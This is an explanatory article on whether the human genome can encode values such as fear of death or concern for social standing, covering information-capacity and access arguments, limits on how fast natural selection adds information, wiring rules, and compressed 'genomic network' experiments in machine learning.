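# Can the genome encode human values and biases? Genetic information limits and how values are learned

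## What it would mean for the genome to encode a value

Whether the human genome encodes values is a question about how inherited DNA affects what people care about. Almost everyone cares about some other people, fears death and minds what others think, so evolution may seem to have written these concerns into human DNA. Neuroscientists encounter the question when they ask how much of the brain's wiring is innate. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) study it too, because they want to make a system care about particular things in the model of the world it learns for itself.

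### Genomes and brains

A genome is the full set of DNA in a cell. DNA consists of two long strands held together by matching pairs of chemical units called bases. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion of these base pairs, according to *Base Pair*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). A gene is a stretch of the genome that carries the information for making a protein or, on wider definitions, a working molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. NHGRI's *Gene* lists roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes in humans, and the protein-making information in them takes up only 1.5% of the genome. Genes affect behaviour through their products, which affect how cells grow, connect and signal, and no gene contains a description of a family or a snake.

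A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is the tiny gap across which one neuron passes a signal to another. The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, objected that this figure is based on four brains, and that a second study of five brains, using the same method, found a much lower number. He thinks the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defended the usual figure. The disagreement doesn't matter for the question about values, because it is tiny compared with the number of synapses, which the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, puts at about a hundred trillion.

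The cerebral cortex is the wrinkled outer layer of the cerebrum, which the *Glossary* of the education site BrainFacts associates with thinking, perceiving, planning and language. The review *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the cortex has about 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the brain's total.

Reward is a signal that strengthens the thoughts or actions that came before it. For example, a rat that gets food after pressing a lever presses the lever more often. A world model is the learned part of a brain or AI system that represents what exists and what will happen. It contains concepts, such as "friend", "money" or "death", that form through experience. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2022) writes that the human world model is probably in the cortex, and that the cortex probably starts life with random connections.

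### Values and biases

A value is something a person cares about and acts for. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz writes that values arouse feeling when activated and set goals that move people to act. Care for one's family is a value. A mother who saves money for a son in another city is acting for someone she cannot see, hear or smell at that moment. Fear of death is a negative value, and it leads people to quit smoking and wear seat belts to avoid an event none of them has experienced. A liking for sugar is simpler because the tongue has receptors for sweetness, whereas no sense organ has a receptor for death or for a son's prospects. A person has to learn what these are before caring about them.

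A bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm of judgement. The philosopher Thomas Kelly gives an account of this kind in *Bias*, which covers objects as well as people. A biased coin departs systematically from the standard that a fair coin sets, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. Occasional random errors are not biases. The sunk cost effect is a standard example from psychology. Someone might sit through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. The norm is that money already spent should carry no weight, because no choice can recover it, and the bias is the tendency to give it weight anyway.

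A bias is a pattern in people's judgements, and it need not correspond to any single circuit in the brain. The claim that the genome encodes the sunk cost effect is much stronger than the claim that people show it.

### Three meanings of "encoded"

NHGRI's *Genome* describes a genome as containing all the information an individual needs to develop and function. This works as an introduction but is too strong if taken literally. A French child's vocabulary comes from French speakers, though on Zador's account, inherited circuitry may provide a scaffold that lets the child learn it quickly. So when someone says that the genome encodes a fear, such as a fear of snakes, it matters how much of that fear they think the DNA contains. How people actually come to fear snakes is a separate, empirical question.

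On the most literal reading, the genome encodes a value through explicit wiring, a specification that lists every connection between neurons. For the fear of snakes, it would list the connections of the whole adult circuit, from the cells that recognise a snake (in the grass, in a photograph, in the word "snake") to the cells that produce the fear, and experience would add nothing. Something close to this seems possible in *C. elegans*, a small worm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, whose wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain. Zador compares what the worm's genome could hold to a lookup table, but he rules out the same arrangement for mammals because the human genome holds at most about a gigabyte, too little for such a list.

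A more modest claim is that the genome encodes only a detector and a fixed response. An innate detector is a circuit that forms without relevant experience and responds to a fixed kind of input. A snake detector might respond to a long, thin, winding shape on the ground and activate cells that make the body freeze and the heart race. The genome could specify the connections through wiring rules, which are short instructions such as "connect to cells carrying marker A". Each rule fixes many connections at once, so the genome would not have to list them individually.

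Zador points out that mice respond defensively to a looming shape, which may help them escape birds of prey, and that rats avoid the smell of fox urine. Turner has doubts about how much the genome can specify, but he does not dispute that it can encode responses like these. He suggests that the genome could wire up a detector for cute faces, since the nerve cells that carry signals out of the eye sit in predictable places.

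A snake detector is limited, however, because it responds to a proxy, a simple detectable cue that usually accompanies the thing that matters. It would fire at a garden hose but not when a friend mentions a cobra in the bathroom, even though an adult who hears this is afraid.

The genome might also produce people who fear snakes without encoding any snake circuit. It would supply learning rules and signals, such as pain and a readiness to learn from a parent's look of alarm. A child who grows up among adults who jump at snakes would then learn to fear them. Because the fear is attached to the learned concept "snake", it extends to a photograph of a snake, the word "snake" and the thought of a snake in the bathroom. Nearly every child would develop the fear where snakes are common and people avoid them, but perhaps none would on an island with no snakes and no stories about them.

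In this looser sense, which might be called reliable development, the genome influences everything a person comes to value. Turner accepts that the genome indirectly helps to specify the whole adult brain, including its concepts, much as programmers indirectly specify a trained network by choosing the training algorithm and the data. The programmers still can't tell when the network is processing the concept "tree", and in his view no inherited circuit can detect when a person is thinking about death.

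Few people defend explicit wiring for the human brain. Many disputes over whether a value is "in the genome" come from confusing innate detectors with reliable development, which is easy to do because both would produce the same traits in adults. If nearly everyone in a population fears snakes, either an innate detector or a shared way of learning in shared surroundings would explain it.

Zador uses "encode" in two senses in the same paper. He argues in the abstract that most animal behaviour "is encoded in the genome", but later writes that "The genome doesn't encode representations or behaviors directly". The two statements are consistent because the first is about where the information for behaviour comes from (mostly evolution, in his view) and the second is about the form it takes in DNA, which is wiring rules. But a reader could quote him on either side of an argument about innate values.

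An experiment can show that a difference in behaviour is inherited without showing what the genome encodes. Zador's most striking example of complex innate behaviour in mammals is burrowing in deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of very different length and complexity, and young mice raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. This rules out the mother's example as the source of the difference. It does not by itself show whether mice are born with a complete digging program or with inherited tendencies that lead, through their own practice, to one kind of tunnel.

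Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, argued over much the same point in the 1950s, in an exchange that Turner cites. Konrad Lorenz held that chicks are born with a tendency to peck. Daniel Lehrman replied that earlier research by Kuo had traced pecking to movements the chick develops inside the egg, and that calling the behaviour innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops. His objection also applies to the phrase "without relevant experience" in the definition of an innate detector, because someone has to decide which experience is relevant. For a chick, that may include experience before hatching.

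Better evidence comes from first encounters and unusual upbringings. If a snake detector exists, a child who has never seen or heard of a snake should react to the first one, at least once the circuit has matured, and should also react to the hose. If the fear is learned, it should be absent at the first encounter and vary with what the people nearby do. Real dispositions may well combine innate structure and learning. Rats, for instance, have place cells, which are neurons that become active when the animal enters a particular spot. Zador reports that a map of space emerges the first time young rats explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form such maps is innate, but which cell stands for which spot depends on where the rat has been.

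### A sensor for smell and none for social standing

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, described the difficulty in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He finds it easy to see how evolution could make an animal like food that smells good. A smell is a chemical, and the nose has a sensor for it. The genome's recipe for building a brain could include connecting that sensor to the dopamine neurons, which neuroscientists associate with reward.

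People also want to be in good standing with others, but no sensor detects social standing. The brain has to infer it from many bits of information, such as who laughed, who did not reply and who got the invitation, and the result is a high-level concept somewhere in the brain. Sutskever said that he did not know how evolution could make people desire something this abstract, and knew of no good hypothesis. He suggested that the genome might single out a location in the brain, then rejected the idea. He claimed only that this kind of encoding is harder to imagine than the encoding of a smell.

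Patel had just raised a similar case. Something in the brainstem, the old structure that links the forebrain to the spinal cord, seems to direct people towards successful mates. But only the cortex can work out what success means in a modern society, so it is unclear how the inherited part of the brain can use that concept to guide people.

Sutskever feels strongly that evolution built in social desires, partly because people have them so reliably, including people with all kinds of mental and emotional difficulties. This is weak evidence, because desires that people reliably develop as they grow up would be just as widespread. The fact that almost everyone cares about social standing therefore does not show that the genome contains anything that detects it. Sutskever also thinks these desires evolved quickly and recently, but by his own account he has not established this. The puzzle remains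 even if children learn to care about their standing, because the genome still has to supply signals that lead nearly all of them to that concern rather than some other one.

### Capacity and access

People often conflate two arguments that the genome cannot spell out a value such as the wish for social standing. The capacity argument is that the genome holds too little information to specify the brain in detail, and therefore its values. Listing a hundred trillion connections would take far more bits than human DNA holds. The access argument is that the genome cannot refer to a learned concept, because DNA cannot determine in advance where or how a given brain will store it. A circuit meant to respond to thoughts about social standing would have to connect to the right neurons before experience had given any neurons that role.

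Either the capacity argument or the access argument could hold even if the other failed. If the human genome were a million times as long, it would have room to list the brain's connections, and the capacity argument would fail. But if people still learned their concepts from experience, and each brain stored "social standing" in its own place and its own code, the longer genome would have no fixed target for its wiring instructions. If instead the genome stayed as it is and the concept formed in the same cells in everybody, a short wiring rule could connect those cells to a reward signal. The access argument would then fail, although the genome would still be much too small to list the brain's connections.

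The capacity and access arguments also rule out different things. A shortage of bits means the genome can't encode a complete wiring list, but it could still encode many separate detectors, perhaps elaborate ones. The access argument applies to one concept at a time, even if the concept would take very few bits to describe. Counts of base pairs and synapses are evidence about capacity, while evidence about access has to come from how much brains differ in the way they store what they have learned.

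## How much information the genome holds, and what that rules out

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. DNA has four bases, so two such questions can identify the base at any position, and each position holds at most two bits. The other base in the pair adds no information because the first determines it. One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it holds at most about 6.2 billion bits. At eight bits per byte, that is 0.78 gigabytes, roughly the capacity of a compact disc.

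Published figures differ slightly because of rounding and because there are two conventions for the size of a gigabyte. Peck and Waxman (2025) give 700 megabytes in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, De Domenico (2025) gives 0.7 gigabytes in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, and Zador rounds up to one gigabyte. Most cells carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are so alike that the second adds very little information.

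### How much of the genome is functional

Each position holds at most two bits. At many positions, any of the four bases would work equally well, so the base there carries no information from natural selection. Biologists find the positions that matter by comparing species. Over tens of millions of years, mutations occur almost everywhere in the genome, so if a stretch of DNA has stayed the same in many species, the most likely explanation is that animals with changes there left fewer descendants. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, describes this as a strong survivorship bias.

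In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) estimated that selection protects 8.2% of the human genome today, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%. They compared the genomes of two mammals and looked for long stretches where no bases had been inserted or deleted. Such stretches would be rare if these mutations did no harm, but they were much more common than chance predicts, and the researchers used the excess to estimate how much DNA is protected. Only 2.2% of the genome has stayed protected in both humans and mice since the two lineages separated, so much of the functional DNA outside protein-coding genes is fairly new.

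Later estimates are similar or somewhat higher. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, from the Zoonomia project's comparison of 240 mammals, cites an estimate that about 13% of the genome is under some degree of constraint. Only 3.53% passes the paper's own, much stricter threshold. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* gives 9.0% to 9.2% for the DNA outside protein-coding sequences. The ENCODE project's far higher figure of about 80% counts any DNA that shows biochemical activity in at least one of the project's tests. Rands and colleagues doubt that such activity is enough to make DNA functional, since a cell may copy DNA into RNA that does nothing useful.

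At two bits per position, 8.2% of the genome comes to about 64 megabytes and 13% to about 100. Peck and Waxman use 7% and get 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books, but they call this method naive because the effect of one base often depends on others. In an extreme version of the NK model, a standard model of evolution, every position affects every other. A population whose genome has 5 million positions starts from a random sequence and acquires only about 17 beneficial mutations before any further single change would be harmful. Selection then protects all 5 million positions, so the naive method would attribute 10 million bits to selection, even though nearly the whole sequence arose by chance.

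The naive count could also be too low. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, agree that functional DNA probably holds less than two bits per base pair, because several different sequences can often do the same job. But they add that DNA with no detectable selection could hold a considerable amount in total, spread across many positions that each have a tiny effect on some trait. The figure of 64 megabytes is therefore only a rough guide. The ceiling of 0.78 gigabytes is much firmer, and it is enough to make the case against explicit wiring.

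### Listing the brain's connections

Zador calculates how many bits it would take to list every connection in the brain. He assumes the brain has 10^11 neurons, so identifying one takes log₂(10^11) bits, or about 37. Each neuron has at least 10^3 synapses, so the list has at least 10^14 entries and takes up at least 3.7 × 10^15 bits. He concludes that the genome is too small to hold this list by a factor of at least a million.

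The shortfall is slightly smaller than he states, since 3.7 × 10^15 divided by 6.2 × 10^9 is about 600,000. He also leaves out the strength of each synapse, which would add a few bits per entry. Five more bits, for example, would raise the factor only to about 680,000.

His list is longer than necessary, however, because it puts each neuron's 1,000 targets in a particular order, which makes no difference to the wiring. There are 1,000! possible orders, and log₂(1,000!) is about 8,500 bits, so ignoring the order saves about 8.5 bits per synapse. That leaves 28 bits per synapse and 2.8 × 10^15 bits in all, still about 450,000 times what the genome can hold. The numbering of the neurons is also arbitrary, but ignoring it saves only about 35 of the 28,000 bits per neuron.

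Other ways of writing the list take more bits. De Domenico considers a table with one bit for every possible pair of neurons, which takes 10^22 bits, most of them zeros. He then considers a list of each neuron's neighbours, using the 64-bit labels common in computing, which takes 1.3 × 10^16 bits. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, consider only the cortex, with about 10^10 neurons, and still find a gap of five to six orders of magnitude between the information needed to specify its connections and the genome's capacity.

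The human genome could in principle have been longer. Zador mentions a lungfish whose genome is more than 40 times the size of ours, but even that is about 15,000 times too small to hold Zador's full list, which would need nearly 2 × 10^15 base pairs. One copy of the human genome is about a metre long when stretched out. A genome that held the full list would be about 600 kilometres long, and every cell would have to contain it.

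The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to hold a complete list of the connections between its neurons. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a table of all possible connections among the worm's 302 neurons has 302 × 302 entries, or about 9 × 10^4 bits, before allowing for the strength of each connection. The worm's genome has about 10^8 base pairs and can hold about 2 × 10^8 bits, over 2,000 times as much. The human genome is about 30 times longer than the worm's, but the human brain has about 14 billion times as many synapses. Although the table would fit in the worm's DNA, it is not necessarily there, since worms may also grow their nervous systems by general rules.

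The human genome could list some synapses individually. If all 64 megabytes of functional DNA were used for this, they could specify about 14 million synapses at 37 bits each, which is every connection of some 14,000 neurons. The same DNA also has to build the rest of the body, including the liver and the immune system, so the actual number must be far smaller.

The count also assumes that each connection needs its own entry. Most conceivable wirings are irregular and have no description much shorter than the full list, so the genome cannot specify them. But a regular wiring can be produced by rules that take very little information to describe. De Domenico adds that such rules do not determine every connection, because random events inside cells and the environment also affect how a brain develops. The count therefore rules out a genome that lists the connections of a human brain one by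 one, but not one that specifies a great deal about the brain more compactly.

### How fast selection can add information

Even if the genome had plenty of room, evolution would need time to fill it. Selection adds information when some individuals leave more offspring than others because of their genes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, gives a simple example in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*. If a couple has 16 children and only two of them reproduce, selection keeps one child in eight, which adds at most three bits. He puts the usual figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, shared among all the genes under selection in the population.

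The geneticist Motoo Kimura had derived a limit of this kind decades earlier. When a better version of a gene replaces a worse one, the carriers of the worse version die earlier or have fewer young. This lowers the population's fitness by an amount he called the substitutional load. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, showed that the information gained per generation is this load divided by the natural logarithm of 2. He estimated the load at 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated that about 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes, had accumulated since the start of the Cambrian period 500 million years ago. He thought this was all the information behind the improvement of higher animals over their Cambrian ancestors.

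In 1995 Robert Worden argued for a similar "speed limit", typically a small fraction of a bit per generation for any one part of an organism's traits. The physicist David MacKay disagreed in his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003). In his model, a population gains at most about one bit per generation without sexual recombination, but can gain on the order of √G bits with it, where G is the genome's size in bits. For a functional genome of 500 million bits, that would be about 22,000 bits per generation. Recombination helps because it keeps mixing genes in new ways, so selection can favour good variants at many positions at once. But MacKay assumed that each gene contributes to fitness independently of the others. Peck and Waxman describe interactions between positions as ubiquitous in living things, which makes his rate doubtful for real animals.

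Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit. They compare the outcomes evolution would produce with and without selection, starting from the same population, and define information as the difference between the two distributions. If selection always installs one particular base where chance would have left any of the four, it has added two bits. On this definition, the information a population gains in a generation is at most

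*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is the population size, *C* measures how much individuals differ in fitness, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual ones. Kimura's and Worden's limits lacked the factor *N*. According to Hledík and colleagues, this is because both assumed that selection works deterministically. Strong selection spends much of its effort on making a variant spread quickly, and the speed leaves no trace in the final genome. Weak selection only shifts the odds a little at each position, but it gains far more information for the same cost in fitness.

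With a population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03, the new limit is 600 bits per generation, or 6 × 10^8 bits over a million generations. That is about a tenth of the genome's capacity. Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that human ancestors gained this much, because some selection was probably strong and therefore costly, and changing conditions could have undone earlier gains.

The disagreement matters most for traits that evolved recently. Modern humans are a few hundred thousand years old, or roughly 10,000 generations, and the split from the ancestors of chimpanzees lies perhaps 250,000 generations back. Multiplying these times by the proposed rates gives very different allowances:

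| Rate per generation | Over 10,000 generations | Over 250,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 bits (Kimura) | 0.4 kilobytes | 9 kilobytes |
| 1 bit (Yudkowsky) | 1.3 kilobytes | 31 kilobytes |
| 600 bits (upper limit from Hledík and colleagues) | 750 kilobytes | 19 megabytes |

This limit covers every trait that changed during the period, including disease resistance and the ability to digest new foods. If the lower rates are roughly right, a value that appeared only with modern humans must consist mostly of small adjustments to older mechanisms. Such adjustments could strengthen an existing drive, since a single mutation can change how much of a hormone receptor a cell makes, but they could hardly produce an elaborate new circuit that recognises social standing. If social desires evolved recently, as Sutskever believes, they would therefore be harder to explain as innate detectors. The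 highest rate would allow much more change, and the limit matters little if people inherited the basis of these desires from primates that lived in groups tens of millions of years ago.

### The "gene shortage"

An older version of the capacity argument is based on the number of genes instead of bits. In *Human Natures* (2000), the biologist Paul Ehrlich argued that humans have too few genes to control more than the most general aspects of behaviour. He assumed about 100,000 genes and at least 100 trillion synapses, or at least a billion synapses per gene. The argument seemed to grow stronger in 2001, when the first drafts of the human genome suggested only 30,000 to 40,000 genes. With today's figure of about 20,000, there are some five billion synapses per gene.

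The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004) that genes do not divide up the brain in this way. He compared a gene to an instruction to make a protein if certain molecules are present in the cell. The same gene can act in billions of cells, and its protein can switch other genes on or off. Biologists have made fruit flies grow eyes on their legs by switching on a single gene there, which sets off many others. Genes also act in combination, so twenty genes that can each be on or off give over a million possible patterns, enough to label as many types of cell.

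Marcus's reply succeeds against an argument that assigns each gene its own share of synapses. Gene counts are a poor guide to the complexity of a nervous system, since *C. elegans* has about as many protein-coding genes as humans. But combining genes does not create extra capacity, because the instructions that determine which cell gets which pattern are also in the DNA and count towards the 6.2 billion bits. Ehrlich was right that the genome cannot specify each synapse separately. His conclusion about behaviour does not follow, because a behavioural tendency does not need its own gene, and the genome does not need to list every synapse involved.

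### Would a list of values fit?

Size alone would not keep human values out of the genome, although some people argue that it would. As an invented example, suppose someone wrote down everything people care about in 10,000 sentences, such as "Look after your children" and "Don't let others think you a coward". At 100 characters per sentence and one byte per character, the list would take up one megabyte, which is less than 2% of the 64 megabytes of functional DNA. Ordinary file compression would shrink it further.

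Time might be a bigger problem. Accumulating one megabyte, or 8 million bits, would take about 28 million generations at Kimura's rate and about 13,000 at the highest rate in the table. But many human concerns, such as care for offspring, have precursors in other mammals, so some of this information could have accumulated before modern humans existed.

The example is unrealistic because no cell can read English. "Look after your children" is a short sentence only for a reader who already knows what children are and what it means to look after them. A genome that contained the value itself would have to produce something that recognises the person's children and what is good or bad for them, and then connect it to motivation. The sentence leaves out the information needed for that recognition, which could be very large. If recognising threats to a child's future depended on one in every 100,000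 of the brain's synapses, that would be a billion synapses, and listing them at 37 bits each would take six times the genome's capacity.

So anyone who argues from the size of the genome against innate values also needs a premise about recognition. It could be that recognising what a value is about takes too many bits, even when the genome uses wiring rules instead of a list. This is plausible for recognising a child's prospects but much less so for recognising a baby's cry, and nobody has measured the number of bits for either. The premise could also be the access argument, that the genome cannot specify the recogniser in advance.

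## How a short genome can specify a large working network

A wiring rule can be very simple. Shuvaev and colleagues give the example "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which produces a grid of any size. Adding a condition, such as connecting only to neighbors of a different type, produces a more complicated pattern but requires almost no extra information.

### Wiring rules

As a worked example, imagine a square sheet of 10,000 cells, with 100 on each side. A chemical seeps in from the left edge and gets weaker towards the right. Every cell carries the same two instructions:

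1. If the chemical is stronger than a set level, make marker A. Otherwise make marker B.
2. Connect to each of the four cells next to you that carries the same marker as you.

If the chemical reaches the set level halfway across, the two instructions produce two separate grids, each 50 cells wide and 100 high. Each grid has 9,850 connections, so the instructions specify 19,700 in all. Listing these one by one using Zador's method would take about 13 bits per connection, or 33 kilobytes in total, whereas the instructions are less than 0.2 kilobytes of text. On a sheet with 1,000 cells on each side, the same instructions would specify almost two million connections.

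Leaving out one particular connection would require an extra instruction of about 14 bits to identify it. With enough exceptions, the instructions would become as long as the list.

Real neurons carry markers too, many of them proteins on the cell surface. The neurobiologist Roger Sperry proposed in 1963 that nerve fibres find their partners by chemical tags, and biologists have since identified many proteins that guide them. In *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed several of these proteins at once in fruit flies, because removing one usually has only a partial effect. A fly has about 50 types of smell-sensing neuron, and each type connects to its own type of partner in the brain. The researchers chose a type that responds to a male pheromone and normally discourages males from courting each other. They raised or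 lowered the levels of five surface proteins only in these neurons, which increased repulsion from the old partner and made a new partner a better match.

Nearly all the fibres moved to the new partner, a type of neuron that promotes courtship, and the rewired males courted other males much more. When the researchers left out any one of the five changes, the rewiring was less complete. The levels of a few proteins can therefore determine whether a smell encourages or discourages a behaviour, so evolution could in principle reverse an animal's response to it by adjusting a few genes.

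Rules can also specify the probability of a connection instead of each exact connection. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes simulations by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who specified only how likely a cell of one type was to connect to a cell of another. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful candidates, adjusted these probabilities until the networks could perform simple computations and control movement without training. The genome can save still more information by reusing one set of instructions to build the similar columns of cells that make up many brain regions.

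### Activity before the senses work

Developing neurons become active before the senses supply input. In mammals, waves of activity sweep across the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, so neighboring cells fire at nearly the same time. If the brain strengthens connections between cells that fire together, these waves can sharpen a rough map of the retina into a precise one. The genome then needs to supply only the rough map, the waves and the strengthening rule. *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development* cites findings from several systems that disrupting the structure of this early activity also disrupted the circuits.

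Some circuits can form without neural activity. Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024), in *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, raised zebrafish larvae in a drug that blocks nerve impulses. After the researchers washed the drug out, the fish could swim, and they followed a moving visual scene with 75–90% accuracy. Raising fish in the dark did not affect this response. At least one visual behaviour in fish therefore needs neither visual experience nor nerve impulses during development, though mammalian circuits may depend on them more.

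### The g-network

Shuvaev and colleagues doubt that simple developmental rules are enough for specialised abilities such as spinning a web, so they used artificial neural networks to search for compact rules that produce a working network. An artificial neural network consists of simple units called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

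The method uses two kinds of network. The p-network, named after "phenotype" (an organism's observable traits), performs the task and stands for the brain. A much smaller g-network, or genomic network, generates the p-network's weights and stands for the genome. One test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The p-network had 784 input neurons, one for each pixel, 800 neurons in the middle and 10 output neurons, one for each digit. That came to about 636,000 parameters, nearly all of them weights. The procedure was as follows:

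1. Each neuron gets a label of ten binary digits. An input neuron's label gives the row and column of its pixel, and an output neuron's label identifies its digit. The middle neurons are simply numbered.
2. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on the images.
3. The g-network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs one number, the strength of the connection between them. It trains until its outputs approximate the p-network's current weights. In practice there is one g-network for each layer of connections and a small extra one for other parameters.
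4. The g-network generates a complete new set of weights, which replaces the trained set. It is too small to memorise the old weights, so it can reproduce only their regularities.
5. The p-network trains again from this new starting point, the g-network trains on the result, and the cycle repeats 500 times.

The researchers then test a p-network fresh from the g-network, before it has had any training of its own. They describe the goal as minimising

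*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*)

where *G* is the set of g-network parameters, the artificial genome. *E*₀(*G*) is the error of the newly built p-network, and the zero indicates that it has had no training. *H*(*G*) is the amount of information in the genome, which the researchers approximate by counting its parameters. The positive number *γ* sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for a shorter genome. A large *γ* favours a tiny genome that builds a mediocre network, while a *γ* close to zero favours one that records every weight. In practice, the researchers choose a size for the g-network and minimise the error at that size.

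A g-network with 1,973 parameters, a 322-fold compression, generated a p-network that classified 94% of new digits correctly before any training. A fully trained network reached 98%, and guessing would give 10%. A g-network with 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression, gave 79%. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the result depended on how the weights were arranged.

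At four bytes per parameter, the 1,973-parameter g-network takes up about 8 kilobytes, a tiny fraction of the roughly 64 megabytes of functional human DNA. Specifying a recogniser with hundreds of thousands of connections can therefore take very little information. This result comes from only one simple task, but it shows that the number of connections in a recogniser is a poor guide to how much of the genome it would need.

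The CIFAR-10 collection is harder, with colour images in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. With 92-fold compression, a nine-layer p-network with about 1.4 million parameters scored 76% before training, compared with 89% when fully trained. The p-network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position in an image. Its designers had therefore already built in one powerful wiring rule, and the g-networks compressed what remained.

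All these ratios are far below the gap of at least 450,000-fold between the human genome and a full list of the brain's connections. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method could reach much higher ratios because doubling the number of neurons adds only one bit to each label, so the smallest possible g-network grows with the logarithm of the number of neurons. But that minimum is only enough to tell the neurons apart. The size needed to build a useful network depends on the task, and CIFAR-10 allowed less compression than the digits did.

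### Learning and transfer

A better start did not make the networks learn faster. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks followed the same learning curve as networks with random weights but started further along it. Wiring for digits did not help with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Networks that started with this wiring learned somewhat more slowly than networks with random weights, as though they first had to unlearn the digits.

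Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better. Copying all the weights of a CIFAR-10 network cut the training needed from about 20 passes through the data to one. Weights from the g-networks did equally well, although the g-networks had 92 times fewer parameters. When the researchers transferred only the first two layers, the g-network version learned faster than the direct copy. When they transferred only the last two, it learned more slowly than a network with random weights. The early layers seem to contain features that many visual tasks share, while the last layers are specific to the original categories. Innate structure that is specific in this way could handicap an animal whose surroundings change.

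Shuvaev and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. In the video game BeamRider, compressed networks played almost as well as fully trained ones from the first episode, even at about 3,500-fold compression. Results were similar in SpaceInvaders.

In HalfCheetah, a simulated animal gets rewards for running forward. After ordinary training, it often moved by tumbling or sliding on its back. With networks built by a g-network, it ran normally from the start and adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50% stronger. The researchers think compression discourages odd solutions that exploit the details of one environment. However, the compression was only 4.9-fold, and the learning curves come from four training runs.

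Unlike evolution, the method feeds the weights that a p-network learns in training back into the g-network, as if a parent's skills could rewrite its DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, although they expect the net effect to be similar to that of Darwinian evolution. Their results show that compact genomes for these tasks exist, but not how long natural selection would take to find one.

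### Networks grown from gene expression

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, used a rule closer to the biology of surface markers. Each artificial neuron makes a certain amount of each of a few gene products, and the weight between two neurons depends on how their products interact. In matrix form,

*W* = *XOX*ᵀ

where *X* contains the amount of each product in each neuron, *O* contains the strength of the interaction between each pair of products, *X*ᵀ is *X* with its rows and columns swapped, and *W* contains the resulting weights. Suppose there is only one gene. If one neuron makes 2 units of its product, another makes 3 and the interaction strength is 0.5, the weight between them is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. With more genes, the weight is the sum over all pairs. Training adjusts *X* and *O* and never changes the weights directly.

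This basic version saved few parameters. To match the 93% accuracy of a simple digit classifier, it needed nine genes and 90% as many parameters as the classifier had weights. The large savings came from arranging the neurons on a sheet and letting each gene's activity peak at one point and fade with distance. Three numbers (two for the position of the peak and one for its spread) describe a gene's activity across a whole layer, however many neurons the layer has. With this version, a digit network about as large as the one in the g-network experiment exceeded 80% accuracy at roughly 4,000-fold compression, or about 150 parameters.

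Barabási and colleagues also selected rules by how well the resulting networks could learn. They used Omniglot, a collection of characters from 50 alphabets. In each trial, a network saw one example of each of five unfamiliar characters, took two training steps and then classified new examples. Uncompressed networks scored 89.5%, those with 25-fold compression 89.3% and those with 1,000-fold compression 83.2%. The g-networks had not sped up learning, but they were optimised only for performance before training. A short genome can apparently provide a readiness to learn as well as a finished skill, if selection favours it. Many values may depend on such readiness.

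More recent experiments have added repeated modules and simulated growth. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to keep track of a stream of binary digits. Each time a network mastered one memory length, it gained another copy of the same module for the next length. A small g-network generated the connections between modules. It hardly grew as modules were added, whereas direct training needed a new set of weights for each module. With modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated wiring also tolerated random changes better than directly trained wiring did. But some g-networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random starting values.

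In *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks*, Medvid, Valenia and Glybovets (2026) grew networks from a single simulated cell. A genome of 54 numbers controlled how chemicals spread, cells divided and fibres followed the chemical gradients. Of 50,000 random genomes, 95.3% produced networks that were poor at balancing a pole on a cart, and later changes in the strengths of their connections rarely helped much. A short genome is therefore useful only if selection finds one of the rare good ones. The network shown in the paper has 7 neurons and 13 connections, which a plain list could describe in fewer than 54 numbers, so the experiment is better evidence that a genome can grow a working network than that it can be shorter than a description of that network.

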